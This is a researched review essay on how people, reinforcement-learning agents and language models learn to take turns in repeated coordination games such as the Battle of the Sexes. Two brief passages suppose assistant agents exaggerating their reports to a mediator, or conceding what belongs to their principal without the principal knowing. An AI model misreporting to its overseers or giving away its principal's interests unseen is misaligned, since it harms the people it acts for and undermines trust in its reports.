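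People seem to carry the idea of having a convention from one partner to the next more than the particular convention. Mohan and Biro brought back 21 players who had developed a colour ranking and paired them with newcomers. The new pairs formed conventions faster than the original pairs had, but they did not adopt the experienced player's ranking.

Without such experience, people can take a very long time to learn to take turns. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues (2005) had people choose repeatedly between a freeway and a side road. If two drivers both took the freeway, each got 0. If they split up, the one on the freeway got 300 and the other lost 100. Players often learned to alternate, but in the example the paper presents as representative, the pair did so steadily only after about 220 of 300 rounds. These players knew that the freeway driver would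 gain at the other's expense when they split up, but their instructions only outlined the payoffs, which may have slowed them down. Among the students in Hong Kong, who had a full payoff table, half of the pairs that succeeded were taking turns by the third round.

### When the prize is worth more on some days than others

In all these games, a turn is worth the same every time. If its value varies, strict alternation is wasteful, because an agent may have to give way when it cares most. *Which Way to Cooperate* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2011) tested how people handle this in an 80-round game between fixed partners. In each round, each player privately drew a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to enter or stay out. A player who entered alone earned their number. If both entered, each earned a third of their own number. Staying out earned nothing.

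Players can cooperate by taking turns entering, which earns a pair 3 points a round on average, or by each entering only on a 3, 4 or 5, which earns 2.88. But only one pair in 31 took turns when players learned each other's numbers after every round, and two in 31 did when they never learned them. Most of the others stayed out on low numbers. A player gives up few points by doing this and can start without the partner's help. Several players tried alternating at first but gave up when their partners did not respond.

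Kaplan and Ruffle then added 100 to every number, so that the draws ran from 101 to 105. A turn was now worth nearly the same in every round, and players gave up a lot by staying out even on the lowest number. Alternation now best described 73 per cent of players when they could see each other's past numbers and 64 per cent when they could not. Nearly all the rest entered every time.

Seeing the partner's past numbers helped both kinds of cooperation. A player who stayed out on a 105 and then entered on a 101 was clearly taking turns. With the original numbers, about three in five players followed the best cutoff when they could see each other's past numbers, compared with fewer than two in five when they could not. Without that information, players could not tell whether a partner who kept entering was greedy or had just drawn high numbers.

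Cooperation in this game also collapsed at the end, as it tends to when only the threat of later retaliation sustains it. With the higher numbers, players who could see each other's draws stayed out about 40 per cent of the time for most of the game, but only 5 per cent in the last round.

### From student pairs to agents

People in these experiments play for their own money, usually small amounts. A student may give up a few cents and enjoy being generous, or may refuse because the split feels insulting. An agent that gives way loses something that belongs to its principal, who may never learn of the conflict. None of these studies had people coordinate on someone else's behalf, so they cannot show whether a representative would concede more or less readily than someone with a personal stake.

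The players also had to communicate through their moves. Agents can usually send messages, and proposing "mornings this week, afternoons next" sacrifices much less than spending 11 rounds at the bad fishing spot. But most of these players could read both sides' payoffs from a table. Arifovic and Ledyard's results with hidden payoffs, where alternation fell to 29 per cent and 5 per cent, are probably the better guide to agents that know only their own principal's wishes.

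Every player in these turn-taking experiments also kept the same partner long enough to remember whose turn it was. Hawkins and Goldstone note that it is unclear how well turn-taking would work among people who change partners every round. An assistant that books meetings with dozens of other agents, or that starts each task with no record of the last, is closer to that situation than to these experiments.

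The length of the game matters when machines are judged against people. Arifovic and Ledyard's alternating pairs took about eight rounds to start alternating when they could see equal payoffs. Many of them would have been just starting when a ten-round game ended, and ten rounds is the length Akata and colleagues used for language models and for people playing GPT-4. Between 30 and 65 per cent of Arifovic and Ledyard's pairs instead settled on one match and stayed there, so two agents that do the same are also behaving as some human pairs did.

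## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Suppose two agents compete for a prize twelve times and each wins six. If the order of winners is ABABABABABAB, the agents are taking turns. If it is AAAAAABBBBBB, A wins the first six rounds and B wins the last six. A measure of fairness that only compares totals gives both sequences a perfect score, and it would give a nearly perfect score to a long series of rounds decided by coin toss. Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning often record thousands of rounds, too many to read one by one, so whether they find turn-taking depends heavily on what they measure.

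### Measuring turn-taking

*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) and the same team's *The Coordination Gap* compare learned behaviour with a pattern the team calls Perfect Alternation, in which n agents each win the prize exactly once in every n consecutive rounds. This fixes the order of wins as well as the totals. If A, B and C win the first three rounds in that order, A must win the fourth, because rounds two to four must also include one win for each agent.

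The team's ALT metrics score how close a record comes to this pattern, with 1 for a perfect match. The main one, CALT, looks at every stretch of n consecutive rounds. In each stretch, let f be the number of different agents that reached the prize at least once, and let τ be the total number of arrivals, counting every agent in a tie. Let m be the number of times an agent failed to reach the prize, added up over the stretch. The score for the stretch is

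(f/τ)² × m/(n(n − 1))

and CALT is the average over all stretches. The first factor falls when the same agent arrives repeatedly. The second falls when several agents arrive at once, because m equals n(n − 1) only if exactly one agent arrives in each round.

For example, suppose three agents play three rounds. B wins the first alone, C wins the second alone, and A and B tie in the third. Three agents have made four arrivals, so the first factor is (3/4)², or 0.5625. Two agents missed out in each of the first two rounds and one in the third, so the second factor is 5/6. The score for the stretch is the product of the two factors, about 0.47.

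With two agents, A and B, the sequence of wins ABABABABABAB has a CALT score of 1. AAAAAABBBBBB scores 0.32, because ten of its eleven pairs of consecutive wins belong to a single agent and score 0.25 each. A sequence in which A always wins scores 0.25. CALT measures regularity, so a lower score does not always mean a less fair division. The sequence ABBABAAB, which Bhaskar's running-total rule produces, scores 0.79 but gives patient agents more equal payoffs than strict alternation does.

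### The Honey-Jar Game

The team applied these scores to the Honey-Jar Game, in which bear cubs compete for a single jar of honey. Each cub starts two steps from the jar. At every step, the cubs choose simultaneously whether to move or stay, and each can see where the others are. The episode ends when at least one cub arrives. A cub that arrives alone gets 100 points. If several cubs but not all arrive together, each gets 100 divided by the number of cubs in the game. If all arrive together, none gets any points. A cub that holds back also gets nothing, whereas the player who gives way in the Battle of the Exes still earns the smaller prize.

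As a chance baseline, the team considered cubs that toss a coin at every step. Such a cub arrives at step t with probability (t − 1)/2ᵗ, because its second move must fall on step t and its first on any of the t − 1 steps before. The probability that two cubs arrive together is the sum of the squares of these numbers, which is 5/27, or about 18.5 per cent. Otherwise, each cub is equally likely to win alone. These odds imply a CALT of 0.48. In 10,000 simulated episodes the score was 0.49, and the cub that collected less got 97 per cent as much as the other.

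The trained cubs used Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table that estimates, for every situation and every action, how much reward will follow. After each action it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action taken, r is the reward received, and s′ is the next situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in s′, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate μ, which was 0.3 in these experiments, determines how much the estimate changes. If an agent's estimate for moving is 20 and it then moves and wins 100, with no further reward to count, the estimate rises by 0.3 × 80 = 24, to 44.

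The agents usually chose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes chose at random to explore. The team reduced the share of random choices from 90 per cent to 0.4 per cent over the first three quarters of training. Training lasted 1,000 episodes with two agents and 385,281 with ten. In one version, the agents saw only everyone's position. In the other, they also saw which agent, if any, had been the sole winner of the previous episode.

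| Agents | Reward fairness, positions only | CALT, positions only | CALT, with last winner | CALT, random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Reward fairness here is the lowest total reward divided by the highest. With three or more agents it was above 0.9, but CALT was far below the level of random play in every group. By the end, the agents rarely won alone. They tended to arrive together, and since a tie gives everyone in it the same reward, their totals stayed nearly equal. A researcher who looked only at these totals would wrongly conclude that the agents were sharing well.

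As a group, the learners also collected less of the available reward than players who acted at random. Three learners collected 52 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for three random players. For ten agents, the figures were 41 and 44 per cent.

Two agents failed differently. One ended up winning every time, while the other permanently deferred. Their reward fairness was 0.49 rather than 0, presumably because the totals include the early exploration period. Agents with a fixed winner always score below random play on CALT, even if they never clash, so a low score alone doesn't prove that agents have no convention. In this game, the losing cub gets nothing whether it holds back or causes a clash, so it has no reason to challenge the winner.

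Knowing the last winner made almost no difference to scores in groups of up to five agents. It raised scores in larger groups, most clearly on EALT, another ALT metric, which multiplies the share of rounds with a sole winner by the share of agents that arrived at least once. Ten agents scored 0.01 on EALT without this information and 0.17 with it, while random play scored 0.18. The higher score does not mean that the agents had begun to take turns. The extra information multiplies the number of situations an agent must learn about, and Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the agents never encountered many of them during training. As a result, their behaviour became more variable and closer to random play.

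The team checked whether the result depended on details of the set-up. Reducing the reward for ties hardly changed the scores. Dividing the 100 points equally among all who arrived also made little difference, except with two agents, whose scores fell further. Three agents using a neural network instead of the table scored 0.126 on CALT, slightly below the 0.134 scored with the table, though 4,721 episodes is very little training for a neural network.

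### A cheaper score for large groups

Calculating CALT means examining n rounds for every stretch, which is slow for large groups. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a faster measure, Rotational Periodicity, which averages a rhythm score and a frequency score for each agent. The rhythm score compares the agent's average wait between wins with the ideal wait of n − 1 rounds, dividing the smaller by the larger. The frequency score is 1 if the agent has exactly an equal share of the wins and falls to 0 if it has none or at least twice that share.

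With ten agents, the calculation took 0.7 seconds instead of 13. In a separate test with 2,000 agents, it was about 1,200 times as fast. The measure ranked 30 sets of results from the Honey-Jar Game in nearly the same order as the main ALT metrics, with rank correlations of at least 0.95.

However, Rotational Periodicity gives AAAAAABBBBBB a perfect score. A has five waits of zero rounds between its wins and then one wait of six, so its average wait is 1, the ideal for two agents. An agent's waits always add up to the number of rounds it did not win, so their average depends almost entirely on how often it won rather than when. Papadopoulos and colleagues report a score of 0.89 for ABBAABBA, but that penalty comes from how the measure treats the start and end of the record and would shrink over a longer run. The measure agreed with CALT in the Honey-Jar Game because agents there failed by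 seldom winning alone, which reduced their number of wins. Where agents might win in long blocks, a researcher would need CALT, or at least each agent's longest wait.

### Why independent learners rarely take turns

An agent that sees only positions starts every episode in the same situation. Once the agents have stopped exploring and their estimates have settled, each does the same thing every time, so the same cub wins every episode or the same cubs collide. *The Coordination Gap* states that agents in both versions could in principle carry out a perfect rotation, but it is hard to see how agents with no memory of past episodes could do so.

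Agents that know who won last have enough information to take turns. If everyone follows the order A, B, C, B should go whenever A has just won. But they first have to settle on an order. Three agents have only two possible rotations, while ten have 362,880, and the cubs can propose one only by moving or staying.

Agents that remember past rounds do not always learn to alternate, even when there are only two of them. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, some learners that could see the last two rounds played Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Some settled on a fixed choice, and others chose one option about 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Drivers who alternated would choose each option half the time.

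The partners also change as they learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as the basic difficulty of learning among other learners, since each change in one agent's strategy changes the best strategy for the rest. Suppose A tries holding back after a win. This benefits A only if B uses its turn and then holds back in return, but early in training B chooses mostly at random. A's table therefore records no reward for holding back, and A stops trying it before B might have learned to reciprocate.

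Deference is much easier to learn than turn-taking. Each agent only has to learn to always move or always stay, and the winner is rewarded immediately. With turn-taking, an agent that gives up a turn in a group of ten must wait several more episodes for its reward, and gets it only if all the others also keep to the order.

The training schedule probably makes this worse. *The Coordination Gap* found that CALT rose early in training, then fell below the random level as all the agents reduced their exploration at the same time. After that, an agent had little to gain from changing its habits unless the others changed too.

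### Learners that do alternate

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, found that a small change to the reward can make turn-taking much more likely. They trained pairs of Q-learners on the Battle of the Exes and made each agent value its reward less when it had fallen behind its partner. If R and R′ are the agent's own total and its partner's total over the last two rounds, a reward of r counts as

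r − α max(0, R′ − R)

The weight α determines how much falling behind the partner matters. Economists would usually call this aversion to disadvantageous inequality, because the agent compares itself with its partner rather than with its own past.

Suppose the prizes are 4 and 1 and α is 0.5. Over the last two rounds, an agent that always gives way has earned 2 and its partner has earned 8. The deferring agent subtracts α times the difference, or 3, so its 1 point counts as −2. A run of clashes, in which neither earns anything, would count as 0, so the agent is better off refusing to defer. If the two alternate, each earns 5 over any two rounds and there is nothing to subtract. Comparing totals over two rounds matters because comparing single rounds would penalise alternation as well.

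Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla simulated 100 pairs of agents for 10,000 episodes. When the loss-aversion parameter α rose from 0 to 0.5, the two agents' shares of the better prize became nearly equal, both when they chose simultaneously and when they could watch each other move. Without loss aversion, agents that chose simultaneously could also learn to alternate, but this required more than 100,000 episodes, a discount factor above 0.995 and a learning rate below 0.5. Agents that could watch each other sometimes learned to keep changing direction, so neither ever reached a prize.

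This evidence has the weakness described at the start of the section, because the researchers measured turn-taking by comparing how often each agent got the better prize. The problem is probably minor in the simultaneous version, because the agents' only input was the result of the previous round. Once their choices were fixed, each result always led to the same next result, so the agents could get equal shares by alternating, perhaps with regular clashes, but not by winning in long blocks.

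The training times also cast doubt on the two-agent result in the Honey-Jar Game. Those agents had a suitable discount factor and learning rate but trained for only 1,000 episodes. They may have ended with a fixed winner because training stopped too soon. However, the games differ, and nobody has reported how these agents behave after 100,000 episodes.

Other learning rules that don't take equality into account can also produce alternation in two-player games. Helbing and colleagues simulated drivers who remembered what had happened in the last comparable situation and sometimes changed their response if its payoff had been below their recent average. Pairs of these drivers came to alternate between the freeway and the side road. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* tested a far more powerful learner, which weighs many possible models of its opponent and plans ahead. Two copies learned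 to alternate in the Battle of the Sexes but had trouble in Chicken because they were too alike.

Ismael Freire and colleagues have tried to reproduce the human results in the Battle of the Exes, using agents with feedback controllers or a memory for past episodes. The human fairness scores were no higher than chance, so matching them would not show that these agents take turns.

Experiments of this kind can show that a convention can arise without anyone designing it, and they can isolate a cause by changing one number, as with α. But they are poor evidence of how often working assistants will take turns, because the outcome can depend on the discount factor or on when training stops, and the agents start with no concept of turns. An assistant built on a language model has learned from a lot of human writing about taking turns, and it will never interact with the same partner 100,000 times.

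### A convention among 24 agents with different tastes

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied a larger group whose members wanted different conventions. "Model-free" means that the agents learned from past rewards which actions to take, as Q-learners do, and did not plan ahead using a model of the world. The 24 agents moved around a grid with 685 berry plants, initially divided equally among five colours. An agent received a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

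Agents could replant unripe berries in a different colour, and berries ripened much faster when many plants shared their colour. All the agents therefore benefited from a field of one colour, but they preferred different colours. A single-colour field is an equilibrium as long as these preferences are not too strong, because an agent that replants a few bushes in its preferred colour loses more from slower ripening than it gains from the new berries. When agents started in an all-yellow field, even those that preferred other colours learned not to replant it.

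Starting from a mixed field was harder. With four groups of six, each preferring a different colour, the agents kept replanting over one another's work and ate relatively few berries. They also more often used a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game. Making one group larger helped in some runs but did not guarantee success.

The clearest convention appeared in a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents. At first each group planted its own colour. Then one of the smaller groups, and later another, began planting red, the favourite of the largest group, even though they preferred other colours. The field became redder as more agents switched. Total planting also fell, which suggests that the agents were undoing less of each other's work.

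The smaller groups deferred to the largest. They benefited because berries ripened faster, but a red berry was worth half as much to them as to an agent in the red group. But 8 agents with a very strong preference could shift the field towards their colour when they faced 16 with a mild one. When four equal groups disagreed, making one colour brighter was enough to make it win, although brightness had no effect on the rewards. The bright colour worked much like a focal point, except that the agents favoured it because their neural networks responded more strongly to brighter things, not because they reasoned about what others would notice.

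Even the successful groups did not make all the plants the same colour. Once about 58 per cent of the plants shared a colour, agents did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. This happened even when all 24 agents preferred the same colour, so disagreement over which colour to plant was not the cause.

A group could share the benefits more equally by choosing red in one episode and blue in the next, but these agents seem poorly suited to that. Köster and colleagues tested whether agents could change conventions quickly. They filled the 24 places in each episode with random draws from 12 trained networks, so the most popular colour varied from episode to episode. The agents kept to the habit they had learned over a long period of training and did not adapt when the group's membership changed.

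### Building fairness into the training

Other researchers make fairness part of what the agents learn rather than waiting for a fair convention to emerge. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) have each agent calculate two possible changes to its strategy, one that would raise its own reward and one that would raise the group's average. If the changes conflict, an agent whose reward is below the average pursues its own reward, leaving out the part of the change that would harm the group. An agent above the average does the reverse. Kim and Sycara prove that all the agents' expected rewards eventually become equal, assuming among other things that such conflicts keep arising.

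Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, change the agents' goal. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected reward plus a weight times the logarithms of the others' rewards. The logarithms make a gain count for more when it goes to an agent that has little. In the weekly call with payoffs of 10 and 7, a patient agent with this goal would prefer alternation to always getting its favourite hour only if the weight is above about 0.84, which means it must care about its partner nearly as much as about itself.

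In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) leave the agents selfish and add a mediator, a separate learning program that selects a leader in each round. The leader chooses first and the others respond. In the Battle of the Sexes, the leader gets its favourite outcome, so alternating the lead gives both agents the same total reward.

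In other games, equal turns at leading can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. In one version of Chicken, the leader can drive straight, which gives it 7 points and the follower 2, or brake, which gives each 6. Suppose two agents take turns leading for four rounds and always drive straight when they lead. Each ends up with 18 points, but if they had always braked, each would have 24.

The mediator tries to maximise the worse-off agent's total points. It uses a record of what each agent has earned to decide who leads next, so an agent that leads selfishly might have to wait to lead again. This incentive against selfishness disappears in the last round, so the mediator can also transfer points between agents at the end.

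After 200,000 training episodes, games with the mediator reached the fairest possible result in Chicken and came close to it in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with either two or four players. Strict alternation did less well, and a permanent leader could produce the most unequal results. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also let the agents vote for a leader, but selfish agents often failed to agree on one. When the researchers removed the transfers at the end, some leaders behaved selfishly in the final round.

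The researchers fixed the followers' responses in these matrix games in advance, so a leader and a follower could not fail to coordinate, whereas two agents booking a call can. The mediator also has to know what every agent has earned. For a weekly call, it would have to rely on the two assistants' reports, which either could exaggerate.

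## Pairs of language models in repeated games

Unlike the Q-learners in the previous section, language models have been trained on a great deal of text about taking turns before they play their first round. Akata and colleagues tested whether this helps, using a ten-round Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs as the weekly call, 10 and 7. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all from 2023 or earlier. Each had to answer with a single token, which is a word or part of a word, so it could not reason in writing before choosing, as current models often do.

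### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

One of the partners was a script that switched options every round, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 could have scored 85 points by switching with it. Instead, GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds, matched the script in five of them and scored 50, while the script scored 35.

GPT-4 was just as inflexible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it never cooperated again after its partner defected once. Defecting raised its score in that game, but refusing to switch in the Battle of the Sexes lowered both players' scores.

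Akata and colleagues tested whether the wording explained GPT-4's failure to alternate. They changed the order and the letters of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and presented the game as a story about a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 still did not alternate. When they gradually changed the payoffs until GPT-4 preferred the other option, it chose that option every time.

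However, GPT-4 correctly predicted the script's next move from round 5 onwards when asked during play, and from round 3 onwards when shown the same game as an outside observer. It could therefore predict that its partner would pick the afternoon and still pick the morning, which earned it nothing, when the afternoon would have earned it 7 points.

Against other partners, GPT-4 was less consistent. If player 1 is A, who prefers mornings, and player 2 is B, who prefers afternoons, then GPT-4 as A gave way in six of ten rounds to a script that always chose the afternoon. As B, it never gave way to a script that always chose the morning, so it scored 0 when it could have scored 70.

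These figures seem to come from single games of ten rounds, and they are unreliable. Three of the other models also chose the morning in every round when they played as A against GPT-4. GPT-4 presumably saw the same history in these games as it did against the script, and the researchers had set it to give its most probable answer. Yet it matched the script's choice in no rounds, and the three models' choices in zero, one and six rounds. The result with the alternating script is much more reliable because it was repeated in so many variants.

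### Predicting the partner's move first

Since GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but did not use the predictions, Akata and colleagues made prediction a separate step. Their method, social chain-of-thought (SCoT), prompts the model twice in each round, first to predict the other player's move and then to choose its own based on that prediction.

The table gives the results for GPT-4 with and without SCoT, using the weekly call in place of the original options.

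| A (prefers mornings) | B (prefers afternoons) | Rounds matched | Rounds in which A chose the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Alternating script | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 with SCoT | Alternating script | 8 | 7 |
| Alternating script | GPT-4 with SCoT | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4 with SCoT | GPT-4 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 with SCoT | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 with SCoT | GPT-4 with SCoT | 10 | 10 |

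SCoT made GPT-4 alternate when it played as A but not when it played as B. As A, GPT-4 failed to match the script's choice in two of the first four rounds, then matched it in every later round. It scored 71 points and the script 65, a large improvement for both. As B, it matched the script in only three rounds, fewer than the five it would have matched by always choosing the same option.

Two copies with SCoT both chose the morning in all ten rounds. A scored 100 and B scored 70. Their total of 170 is the same as under alternation, but their convention was deference, with B giving way each time.

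In the other games, GPT-4 with SCoT seems to have opened with the morning as either player, which suggests how this came about. Even as B, who prefers the afternoon, it failed to match a script that always chose the afternoon in only one round, and it matched a script that always chose the morning in every round. Two copies that both open with the morning match in the first round. If each then predicts that the other will choose the morning again, that first match becomes a precedent and neither has a reason to switch.

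The morning may have been the opening choice only because it was option J, which the rules listed first. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 chose J in every game, whether or not they preferred it, so two copies of either model also matched in every round. A perfect matching score between copies can therefore come from a habit unrelated to either side's preferences. Akata and colleagues left several smaller models out of the main experiments because those models picked the first option more than 95 per cent of the time.

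A model that responds to its predictions also gives way to one that does not. When GPT-4 with SCoT played plain GPT-4, the pair settled on the plain model's favourite whichever seat each model took. With the SCoT version as A, A scored roughly 63 points and B 90, whereas in the game between two plain copies A probably scored 42 and B 60. Predicting therefore helped the SCoT version, but it helped its inflexible partner more. Stastny and colleagues found a similar result with agents that could adapt to several standards of fairness.

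### People playing against GPT-4

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told participants that they might face a person or a machine, but everyone faced GPT-4. They randomly assigned each participant to play either the plain version or the one with SCoT.

In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher against the SCoT version and matched its choice more often. The estimated effect was 0.74 for the average score (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15) and 0.33 for matching (0.15 to 0.51). The researchers describe such estimates as standardised, so they don't convert directly to points or percentages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimated effect on people's scores was 0.10, with an interval that includes zero (−0.31 to 0.51). People were also more likely to mistake the SCoT version for another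 person.

These measures do not show that people and the model took turns. The SCoT version tends to give way, so a person who insisted on one option would also have matched it more often and scored more. Distinguishing turn-taking from insistence would require knowing how often each side got its favourite option.

### Four models, five languages and two personalities

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used the same payoffs and also ten rounds, but compared models from four companies in February 2025: Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o (GPT-4 in the paper's list of models). Both agents in a game ran on the same model. The prompt told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, and the researchers tested every combination in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. They ran each version ten times, and the agents did not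 exchange messages.

All four models matched more often as the rounds went on, but they ended far apart.

| Model | First round | By the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | often matched | matched almost always |
| GPT-4o | mostly mismatched | matched moderately often |
| Mistral Large | mostly mismatched | still mismatched fairly often |
| Llama 3.1 405B | mostly mismatched | largely uncoordinated |

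Scores fell sharply when agents were told to be selfish, as one would expect if both then held out for their favourite. With every model, agents playing in French did better than those playing in other languages. The reason is not obvious, since the payoffs were the same and native speakers had corrected the translations.

The models are hard to compare because the curves average over all the personalities. A model that follows the instruction to be selfish more faithfully will mismatch more often, and so will appear worse at coordinating. Llama's poor result could reflect either weak coordination or closer adherence to that instruction. Identical agents need some randomness to start coordinating, but a lack of it did not cause Llama's result, because Llama ran at a setting that left a good deal of chance in its answers.

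Buscemi and colleagues' record of each round shows whether the two agents matched, but not whose preferred option they matched on. The pair's combined score doesn't show this either, because every match adds 17 points whichever option the agents choose. Near-perfect coordination by Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore mean that its agents took turns or that one of them always gave way. Claude also varied more from round to round than the other models, but either alternation or early mismatches followed by consistent matching would produce that variation.

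When the same researchers asked the models about classic games, the models could describe both the games and the recommended strategies. They still identified the Prisoner's Dilemma when it was disguised as a story about survivors of a plane crash. The Battle of the Sexes is nearly as famous, so a model that alternates in an experiment may be reproducing a textbook solution, and might not alternate in a scheduling conflict.

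### A longer game with a pattern in the prompt

Ten rounds may be too few. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, ran games of at least 200 rounds with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight reasoning model. From round 200 on, each game had a 0.75 probability of continuing to the next round. Two fresh copies of the model played each other. Kang repeated each version 20 times, and the scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

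The copies chose their moves by one of three procedures. In the first, the model picked an option directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. The second was SCoT. The third, which Kang calls posterior-sampling best response, works as follows in each round:

1. The model receives the rules, the history and a list of strategies that its partner might be following, such as "always J" or "J, F, J, F and so on". It names one of them, and the prompt asks it to name more plausible strategies more often.
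2. An ordinary program takes that strategy as given and simulates the coming rounds, trying out each strategy on the agent's own list against it.
3. The program adds up the points for each and plays the next move of the best one.

Suppose A's language model describes the partner's pattern as "alternates, starting with the morning". The program then calculates that, over the next four rounds, always choosing the morning would earn A 20 points, always choosing the afternoon would earn 14, and alternating in step with the partner would earn 34, so A alternates. If the description had been "always chooses the afternoon", the best plan would have been to choose the afternoon every time, for 28 points. The program plans around whatever pattern the model attributes to the partner, fair or unfair.

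All three procedures led to a match in every late round of every game. GPT-4 did worse, but the comparison is loose because Kang's copies had far more rounds to settle and all their prompts contained the list of strategies. The score counts a match on either option, so it does not show how many pairs, if any, were taking turns.

In a second experiment, Kang added a line to the prompt telling each copy to "strongly expect" its partner to follow a particular strategy. For the Battle of the Sexes, the strategy was apparently turn-taking, with one option in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. The score was now the share of late rounds in which both copies followed this pattern.

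| Procedure | Some match (either version) | Named pattern, payoffs known | Named pattern, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling a hypothesis and planning | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

In the version with unknown payoffs, each copy saw only its own rewards, with random noise added. The program kept a set of candidate payoff tables, which included the true one, and used the rewards to estimate how likely each table was. It then drew one table at random according to those probabilities and used it to plan.

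The two copies in the last row got a perfect score by following a convention they were given, rather than one they arrived at themselves. Turn-taking, with the order of turns specified, was on the list of strategies, and the prompt told each copy that the other would follow it. Neither copy had to make the first concession or guess how the other would interpret the first match. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can carry out a convention given to both of them. This is still useful to know, because a developer or a meeting platform could give real assistants a convention in the same way.

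Kang takes the failure of the other two procedures as evidence that agents looking only one move ahead cannot sustain a pattern that depends on future rewards. This explanation makes sense for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating means giving up points now, and likewise for Kang's promotion game, in which two brands take turns offering discounts. But it does not fit the Battle of the Sexes, where turn-taking is stable however little the agents value future rounds, as Kang also finds in an appendix.

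The zeros are also hard to explain if the prompt prescribed turn-taking. With unknown payoffs, pairs using direct choice or SCoT matched in every late round but never did what the pattern prescribed. A pair that always chose mornings would have agreed with a turn-taking pattern in about half of the rounds. To score 0, the pairs must have alternated in exactly the opposite order in every game, or the pattern in the prompt was not turn-taking. Kang also lists staying on one option as a cooperative equilibrium of this game and does not say which of the two the prompt named. If it named a single fixed option, the zeros would mean only that the pairs had settled on the other one.

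The experiment therefore supports the claim that sampling and planning can carry out a named convention better than the simpler procedures. I think it is weaker evidence about turn-taking in particular.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The experiments accompany a proof about agents that play the same game forever. Each agent starts with expectations about its partner and uses Bayes' rule to update them on new evidence. The proof also assumes that no agent treats as impossible something that later happens, and that each agent eventually responds almost as well as possible to what it expects.

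Kang proves that under these conditions, with probability 1, play from some round onward always stays close to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

The argument has two steps. First, an older theorem about learning shows that the agents' predictions of what will actually happen become accurate. This holds even though the partner is also learning and keeps changing its behaviour, because the partner's way of learning is itself a fixed rule that turns any history into a next move. The agent only has to predict what that rule will produce. Second, if every agent responds nearly optimally to nearly correct predictions, none of them can gain much by doing something else, which is what an approximate equilibrium means.

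The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. It also doesn't select an equilibrium, so B could defer forever without contradicting anything Kang proves.

The proof also does not show that language models meet its assumptions. Kang cites research in which models use the examples in a prompt much as Bayes' rule would, but this is only some evidence for an analogy. The result for the sampling procedure requires the partner's true strategy to be on the agent's list. Kang could ensure this in the analysis by writing the lists, but an assistant that meets a stranger's assistant has no such guarantee. The result also assumes that an agent carries out the plan it has selected, whereas the program in the experiments drew a new hypothesis every round.

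Kang proves a weaker result for SCoT. If all the agents predict one move ahead, always respond the same way to the same prediction, and learn to predict correctly, then they eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round. In the Battle of the Sexes, this means only that they choose the same option.

### Following turns and starting them

Akata and colleagues found that SCoT led GPT-4 to alternate, while Kang's SCoT pairs did not follow the pattern in the prompt. The difference in partners may explain this. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a script that kept switching no matter what GPT-4 did, so each round added evidence of the pattern, and after four rounds GPT-4 could predict the next move and respond to it. In Kang's games, the partner was another copy of the same model, which was also choosing its moves in response to its partner's.

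An agent that always gives the best response to its prediction of the other's choice cannot start taking turns on its own. Suppose A and B have both chosen the morning several times, so each predicts that the other will choose it again. B would prefer the afternoon, but it would lose the match by switching alone, so it chooses the morning again and confirms A's prediction. Two such agents can alternate only if both expect the switch in the same round, which might happen by accident or because of a signal from outside the game. This is how the two SCoT copies in Akata and colleagues' experiment could match ten times out of ten without B ever getting its favourite.

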